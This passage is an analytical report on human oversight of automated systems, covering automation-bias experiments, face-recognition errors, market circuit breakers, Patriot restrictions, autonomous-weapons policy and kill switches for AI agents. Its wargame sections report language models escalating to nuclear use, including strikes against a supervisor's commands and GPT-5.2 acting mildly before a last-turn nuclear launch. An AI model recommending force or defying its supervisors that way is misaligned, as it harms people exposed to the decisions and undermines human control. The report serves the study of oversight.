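Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Except for the practice scores, the figures in the table come from the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

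| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials compared | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials in which it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all trials compared | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues also conclude from the last row that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. The counts do not establish this. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier trials each should have received it about 520 times. The comparison covers 516 trials, so it seems to include trials where the AI merely repeated the cadet's own answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that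 answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

### Why the cadets did better

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decisions, and this training may explain the result. But nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They took part three years later, after chatbots had become familiar, and 72 percent of them were men, compared with 43 percent of the public group.

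They were also better at the task. The public group's practice scores were little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. AI education is a doubtful explanation too. In the same analysis, people's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, although a test for a steady rise or fall could miss the kind of curve that Horowitz and Kahn expected.

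Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, while the young public group hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' reaction as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested source more is sensible in ordinary life, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were relying on an uninformative label. Patriot crews relied on a similarly unsupported assurance in 2003.

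Both groups treated advice from an AI much as they treated advice from a human analyst, so the experiment may have measured a general willingness to accept advice more than a particular trust in AI.

People might make more automation-bias errors with a real system than the cadets did in the experiment. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas a system in service might be right for months. Earlier studies cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiment also could not measure how often people fail to act when a system raises no alarm. The cadets faced no penalty for wrong answers, since they earned a small course bonus just for completing the survey.

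### Checking a face against the software's answer

People who compare faces for a living aren't necessarily good at it. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else. On another test they did no better than students, and experienced officers were no more accurate than newer ones. Some individuals did very well, however, so a passport office might gain more by testing applicants' face matching than by giving existing staff more practice.

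The task is harder with the lookalikes that a face search returns. A second study by White and other colleagues, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), used candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made the wrong decision on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did as badly as students, but specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate.

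Knowing the software's answer also changes how people judge faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some pairs were labelled as already judged the same or different by a computer or a person. The label moved the ratings by a full step on the scale, whether the judgement was attributed to a computer or a person.

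The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching pairs as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to accept a pair as a match when it was labelled "same" and more when it was labelled "different". An officer who already knows that the software has found a match is therefore a weaker check than one who compares the pictures first. This may help to explain why so many of the wrongful arrests went ahead even though someone had compared the pictures by eye.

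### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the machine's advice. Every participant in the aircraft experiment did this, so the experiment cannot show how much it helps. More people might have followed wrong advice if the advice had come first.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations from the machine help less reliably, because those that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

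Selection and specialist training look promising for face matching, given the facial examiners' results. But the examiners had chosen or been chosen for that work, so the 20-point difference doesn't measure how much training would help an average officer. The evidence on cadets has the same weakness. A better test would randomly assign officers to receive the training or not, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

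### Language models in a 14-day wargame

Human supervision matters more if an AI adviser tends to recommend force. In 2024 Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published an influential test of whether language models do so, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how eight copies of one model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Every day they chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The game had three possible starting points, which were a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

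All five models tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one without further training on human ratings of its answers. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. They add that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's commands.

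Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version of the wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether simple changes would make the model less aggressive. They ran ten games with each setting. One change was to lower the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Another was a short instruction to write private thoughts before acting, either about balancing goals against risks or about de-escalation.

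| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Thoughts about goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Thoughts about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment is too small to support this, since it used one model and one starting situation. With the best prompt, the countries still escalated over the 14 days, though by less. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model could have scored well by giving in to every demand.

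### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer, harsher game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced.

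At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once, when Gemini did so. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and a simulated accident raised it. Payne built these accidents into the simulation to represent technical failures and disobeyed orders, and they affected 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level actions. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, so some of the tactical nuclear use may also have been unintended.

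Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and never won. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. In one game it announced or took fairly mild steps for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the last turn. Tests using only open-ended crises would have made the model look unusually restrained. Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline.

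The games with a deadline also had different scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deadlines. Only 12 games had a deadline, so a few unusual ones could change the percentages considerably.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A player who conceded would usually have lost ground and received nothing in return, which may explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, a result Payne finds alarming. The scoring did little to reward bargains like the one in 1962, when Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in exchange for American promises. The results show that these models will use nuclear weapons to win a game that favours force. That is worrying, but the results are a poor guide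 to what the same models would recommend in a real crisis.

### The same model in three tests

Two other 2026 studies that included GPT-5.2 got very different results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in crisis scenarios written by international relations experts. The five options ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons, and no option earned points. The researchers collected about 380,000 answers, including answers to questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

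Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, presented the decision whether to launch a nuclear strike as the last move of a board game. The model advised a country that had already armed its nuclear weapons, against an opponent with none. In the prompt, Touchent told the model that a launch would win immediately, that there could be no retaliation and that the country's leaders expected to win. The prompt contained no mention of civilians.

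| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear weapons used |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Many moves against a rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Many moves against a rival | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | One final move, no retaliation possible | 100% of runs |

The gap exists partly because a longer game offers more chances to use nuclear weapons. Games with a deadline lasted 11 turns on average, and a player who used the weapons on 2 percent of turns would use them at least once in about 20 percent of 11-turn games (1 − 0.98¹¹). That is still far below 100 percent, so most of the difference probably comes from what the tests reward and leave out. A single figure for how often a model "goes nuclear" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the game.

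In the study by Jensen and colleagues, the models recommended threatening a nuclear strike more often than using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 percent of the answers recommended such a threat. The researchers worry that AI advisers that suggest these threats so readily could make them seem normal.

### How wording, country and language change the advice

In the same crises, Jensen and colleagues changed only which country the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. The difference may reflect real policies rather than bias, because some countries rely on nuclear threats more than others do. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It significantly changed the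 results for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

The advice was also inconsistent. The researchers put each question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in these crises, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

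Touchent found that the language of the prompt could also affect whether a model launched. When the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent gave the model an English prompt that also specified which language to reason in, it launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese.

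The model's Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, although the prompt did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the bombings of 1945, influenced the model during training. This is plausible but unproven, as nobody outside the company can inspect the training data. The jump from 40 to 93 percent may matter more in practice, because an official could add an instruction to reason in English without suspecting that it would change the advice. Five of the nine models Touchent tested, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language.

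According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. No state is known to have given a language model the authority to launch them. A model is more likely to influence such a decision by summarising intelligence or drafting options. The danger then depends partly on whether officials notice bad advice, which none of these studies of language models measured. The aircraft experiment cannot show whether they would, because officials cannot check a recommendation to threaten an enemy against a picture, as people can with a wing shape.

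### People in the same crisis

A test of language models is easier to interpret if people play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. Teams of experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models simulated the responses of similar teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly in some individual actions and in strategy.

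Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated decisions. A government that used such models to rehearse a crisis could therefore underestimate how much the outcome depends on who makes the decisions.

In later papers, Payne writes that the models in this study were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that models can be more aggressive. The more cautious wording fits the study's own summary better. The study's scenario had no nuclear options, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players, so these studies give no direct evidence on whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models did. Payne points out that no country has used them in war since 1945, but leaders in real crises had to fear real deaths. Students or officials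 playing Payne's game for territory might also have used nuclear weapons.

### Answering a cyberattack

In experiments, people have been fairly restrained in responding to cyberattacks. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) described attacks on the United States to members of the American public, varying the means of attack but keeping the damage similar. People were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional or nuclear one. Schneider also found that players in wargames at the US Naval War College seldom answered a cyberattack with military force.

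The language models in the 2024 wargame escalated after a cyberattack, but they also escalated from a neutral start, so their behaviour was not necessarily a reaction to the attack. This makes the models hard to compare with these survey respondents, who also faced different scenarios, had different options and did not have to act on their answers.

This reluctance is some reassurance about the risk of a flash war, but only where a person makes the decision. Survey respondents and wargame players had time to consider what a cyberattack meant and whether it justified killing anyone.

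## What happened when safeguards were introduced

Organisations usually add safeguards after a disaster, which can make the safeguards look more effective than they are. A firm that has just had its worst day in ten years will probably have a better year afterwards, whatever it changes. Other things also usually change at the same time as the rules, so a before-and-after comparison has to account for them.

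### Limits on orders and prices

In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted its market access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check every order automatically, so the check works even if nobody notices a problem. Brokers must block any order that is clearly mistaken or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists the resulting risk controls among recent improvements to the market, but their introduction alone does not show that runaway orders became less common.

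In its best-known test, the SEC's market access rule failed to prevent Knight Capital's runaway orders in August 2012. The rule had applied for about a year, but Knight's $2 million limit could not stop an order. Cases where the rule worked are harder to find, because orders that a broker blocks never appear in the public record of trades.

In June 2010 the SEC also approved a trial of pausing trading in individual shares after sudden large price moves. On 31 May 2012 it approved a stronger mechanism called "limit up-limit down", according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Exchanges now calculate a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and prevent trades outside it. For the largest companies the band is usually 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

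The bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy pushed prices down before New York opened at 9:30 a.m. The most heavily traded S&P 500 fund fell more than 5 percent below its previous close before the opening, and E-mini futures hit their own 5 percent limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts that day in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds (ETFs) that trade like shares. But Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* reports that an SEC commissioner cited an estimate of more than 1,000 ETF halts, about 85 percent of the total. The figures are consistent if 1,278 was the total for all securities, since 85 percent of that is 1,086. Trading in each affected fund would then have halted about three times on average.

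A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy the fund when it is cheap and sell those shares. This trade is risky when some of the shares are halted or have not opened, because nobody knows exactly what the fund is worth. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that morning. Halts meant to calm trading in individual shares had probably weakened the trading that normally closes such gaps.

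ICI, the American fund industry's trade body, blamed the trading rules rather than the funds. ICI has an interest in that conclusion, but the heads of two exchange companies agreed. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges made the disruption worse by responding at different times and in different ways. The exchanges later agreed on more consistent procedures. The SEC (2017) published an exploratory analysis of how the halts affected linked options and futures, which can keep trading when a share stops.

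The bands were one of several differences between this day and the Flash Crash, so comparing the two does not isolate their effect. The 2015 fall began with overnight news, and by then regulators had banned "stub quotes", placeholder offers at prices such as one cent that had produced many of the absurd trades in 2010. Exchange-traded products had also grown from $237 billion in 2004 to more than $2 trillion. The bands worked automatically, but they replaced some badly priced trades with periods when investors could not trade.

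### Rushing to sell before a halt

A halt could also speed up a fall if traders sell early to avoid being trapped. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a trader can sell a share now for $93 (the figures are invented). If trading continues, she expects to get $94 later. If the exchange closes for the day, she expects only $90 tomorrow. With h as the chance of a closure, waiting is worth

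94(1 − h) + 90h = 94 − 4h

The trader should sell now if the chance of a halt is above 25 percent. That chance rises as the price nears the limit, so more traders sell, which makes a halt even more likely. If the halt lasted only five minutes and cost her 50 cents, waiting would be worth at least $93.50 and she would have no reason to rush.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled a market that closes after a large fall. They found a magnet effect, in which the prospect of closure makes prices more likely to reach the limit as they get near it. China's experience in January 2016 looks similar. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and on the second occasion prices fell from the first limit to the second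 within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, since investors were already nervous, but the two limits were close together, and anyone who hadn't sold before the second was reached couldn't sell until the next trading day.

The American market-wide breaker has wider gaps between its thresholds, which are falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent, and only the last ends trading for the day. It triggered four times in March 2020. An industry working group concluded that the pauses had calmed the market and found little sign of a magnet effect. Its evidence was limited to four halts in one crisis, and its members included the exchanges that run the breaker. Still, the evidence suggests that the length of a halt matters as much as whether there is one.

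### Taking away Patriot's authority to fire

After a Patriot battery shot down the Navy F-18 in April 2003, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to request approval to fire at a ballistic missile, and that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat.

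In an invented example, a radar detects a missile 90 seconds before impact, and the crew must launch an interceptor at least 30 seconds before impact, which leaves 60 seconds. If the crew needs 20 seconds to check the track and 15 to report it, the controller has 25 seconds to decide and reply. If a second missile arrives at the same time, the decision about it might have to wait until the controller has replied about the first.

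After the restriction, Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it also fired no more interceptors. Hawley says that, by luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Patriot had made two mistakes in 11 engagements before the restriction, and there were no later engagements to compare. The restriction may have prevented a third accident, but nobody learned how many real missiles it would have let through.

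The Army also increased oversight of the launch decision, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient. Similar limits on Patriot's authority were still in force in 2017, so even a long safe record would not show which change had helped.

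For about 20 years, American air defences had also been subject to a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, the requirement had little effect because developers and commanders considered it met if somebody was sitting at the console.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, leaves similar room for interpretation. The current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before they enter service.

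The directive exempts from its strictest review any weapon that defends bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks, if an operator supervises it and it targets objects rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify. The exemption is understandable because these attacks leave operators the least time to approve firing, but they are also the attacks in which supervision is hardest. The directive excludes cyber weapons altogether, so it would not restrict software that strikes back at a suspected hacker.

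Some of the directive's less prominent rules address past failures more directly. A weapon's display must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. Such a display might have warned the tactical director in 2003 that moving the launchers to "ready" would cause one to fire. The directive also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September. Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 text on 16 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a replacement. The Pentagon may have written one without releasing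 it.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes an attempt to legislate. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. Those reports could provide a count of failures, which the Patriot record lacks.

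Developers do not always follow written policies. The GAO, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a separate set of guidelines from 2021. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest.

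ARI, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Participants in the aircraft experiment had more than five seconds, and many still followed wrong advice. ARI would also exempt time-critical defensive systems, so its rule would probably not have applied to the Patriot launches of 2003. Anna Mysyshyn, a researcher on AI governance, raised a more basic objection at a congressional hearing in September, saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

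### Detroit's rules and Europe's

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and accepted rules that go further than calling a match "only a lead". Officers may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition search, or on a search followed directly by a line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before holding a line-up. The police also agreed to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

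The line-up rule addresses a known cause of wrongful arrests. It works only if officers obey it, but a judge can check later whether the independent evidence existed, which is easier than checking how carefully an officer compared two photographs.

Detroit's face searches have reportedly fallen by 91 percent. This makes it hard to tell whether the remaining searches have become safer. Detroit police are known to have made at least three wrongful arrests after face searches between 2019 and 2023, or about 0.6 a year. At that rate there would be about 1.5 in the two and a half years after the settlement. If the only change were 91 percent fewer searches, there would be about 0.14, and the chance of having none would be

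e^(−0.14) ≈ 87%

Even if there have been no wrongful arrests since 2024, that is therefore little evidence that the line-up rule works. Some may also have happened without being reported yet, since such arrests can take years to become public. Detroit had also tightened its rules in 2019 and 2023, before the settlement.

Fewer searches could leave some crimes unsolved, which a count of wrongful arrests would not show. Officers can also receive a match from elsewhere, as Fargo's detectives did from West Fargo. Limiting a force's own searches would not prevent an arrest based only on such a match, but requiring independent evidence before any arrest would.

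Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Police may use it to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. They normally need permission beforehand from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start without it if they request it within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.

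These limits reduce how often police can use live cameras and would work even if officers were careless in comparing faces. But they do not cover searches that start with recorded footage, like those that led police to Williams and Dillon. Such searches fall under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. No one can compare results before and after these rules until they apply.

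One of the postponed duties requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can exempt the police if this would be disproportionate. If each reviewer accepted 14 percent of false matches, as passport officers did in the experiment described earlier, and they judged independently, about 2 percent would get past both (0.14 × 0.14). But both would see the same lookalike, and the second might know the first's answer, so the true figure could be much closer to 14 percent.

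### Slower updates and less access

Soon after the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike changed its sensor to check that a value exists before trying to read it. The company also now releases detection rules in stages and lets customers control when they receive them. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1 percent of the affected computers first and stopped the release in time, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Software can stop a release automatically when it detects that computers have stopped responding.

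Staged release makes most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack. It also misses any fault that stays hidden during the early stages. CrowdStrike's staged release of its program, for example, had not revealed the missing 21st value. Companies therefore still need to test updates in unusual conditions, however slowly they release them.

Microsoft announced in 2025 that security companies in its partner programme would have to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also gave some of them an early version of a Windows platform that lets security products run outside the kernel. A crash there should leave the computer running, but perhaps without protection. That is harder to notice than an outage, and an intrusion could go undetected for weeks. Microsoft also added an automatic recovery feature so that technicians would not have to repair each computer by hand.

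These changes should make a repeat less damaging, but a few years without a serious accident would not prove it. Security updates caused serious accidents at Symantec in 2007, McAfee in 2010 and CrowdStrike in 2024, or about one every six years. At that rate, there would be about a two in three chance of going two and a half years without another, even if the reforms had done nothing. The number of computers that each faulty update disables would be better evidence, because small failures are more common than global ones.

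### Kill switches for agents

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England considers it unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. In June 2026 she argued for kill switches that could stop faulty agents. She also warned in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that AI was improving faster than central banks had expected. The length of software task that the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and their progress in finding cyber weaknesses in the spring of 2026 had surprised the Bank.

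A hypothetical example supports her view of human approval. If an agent took 2,000 actions a day and a person spent 30 seconds checking each, the checks would take almost 17 hours. A firm could hire more checkers, but an agent that has to wait for them loses much of its advantage. More likely, people would approve actions without reading them, and the approval step would provide no real oversight.

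A kill switch avoids this problem only if its trigger doesn't depend on constant human attention. Knight's staff were watching but did not know which system to stop. An automatic trigger, like the order freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, can act without waiting for a person, but a firm would have to decide how many needless interruptions to accept. Someone must also keep reviewing the trigger, or it may be forgotten like Citigroup's 15 percent threshold.

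Stopping an agent may also leave a fund with a loan to repay and shares it cannot safely hold, so a person has to sell the shares in a falling market. A switch for the whole market would stop agents that are buying as well as those that are selling. If agents learned to expect a shutdown, some might sell before it, as traders may do before a long halt.

Firms could test part of this by switching off an agent on an ordinary day, without warning staff, and timing how long staff take to find out what the firm owns, which orders are still open and who has authority to trade.
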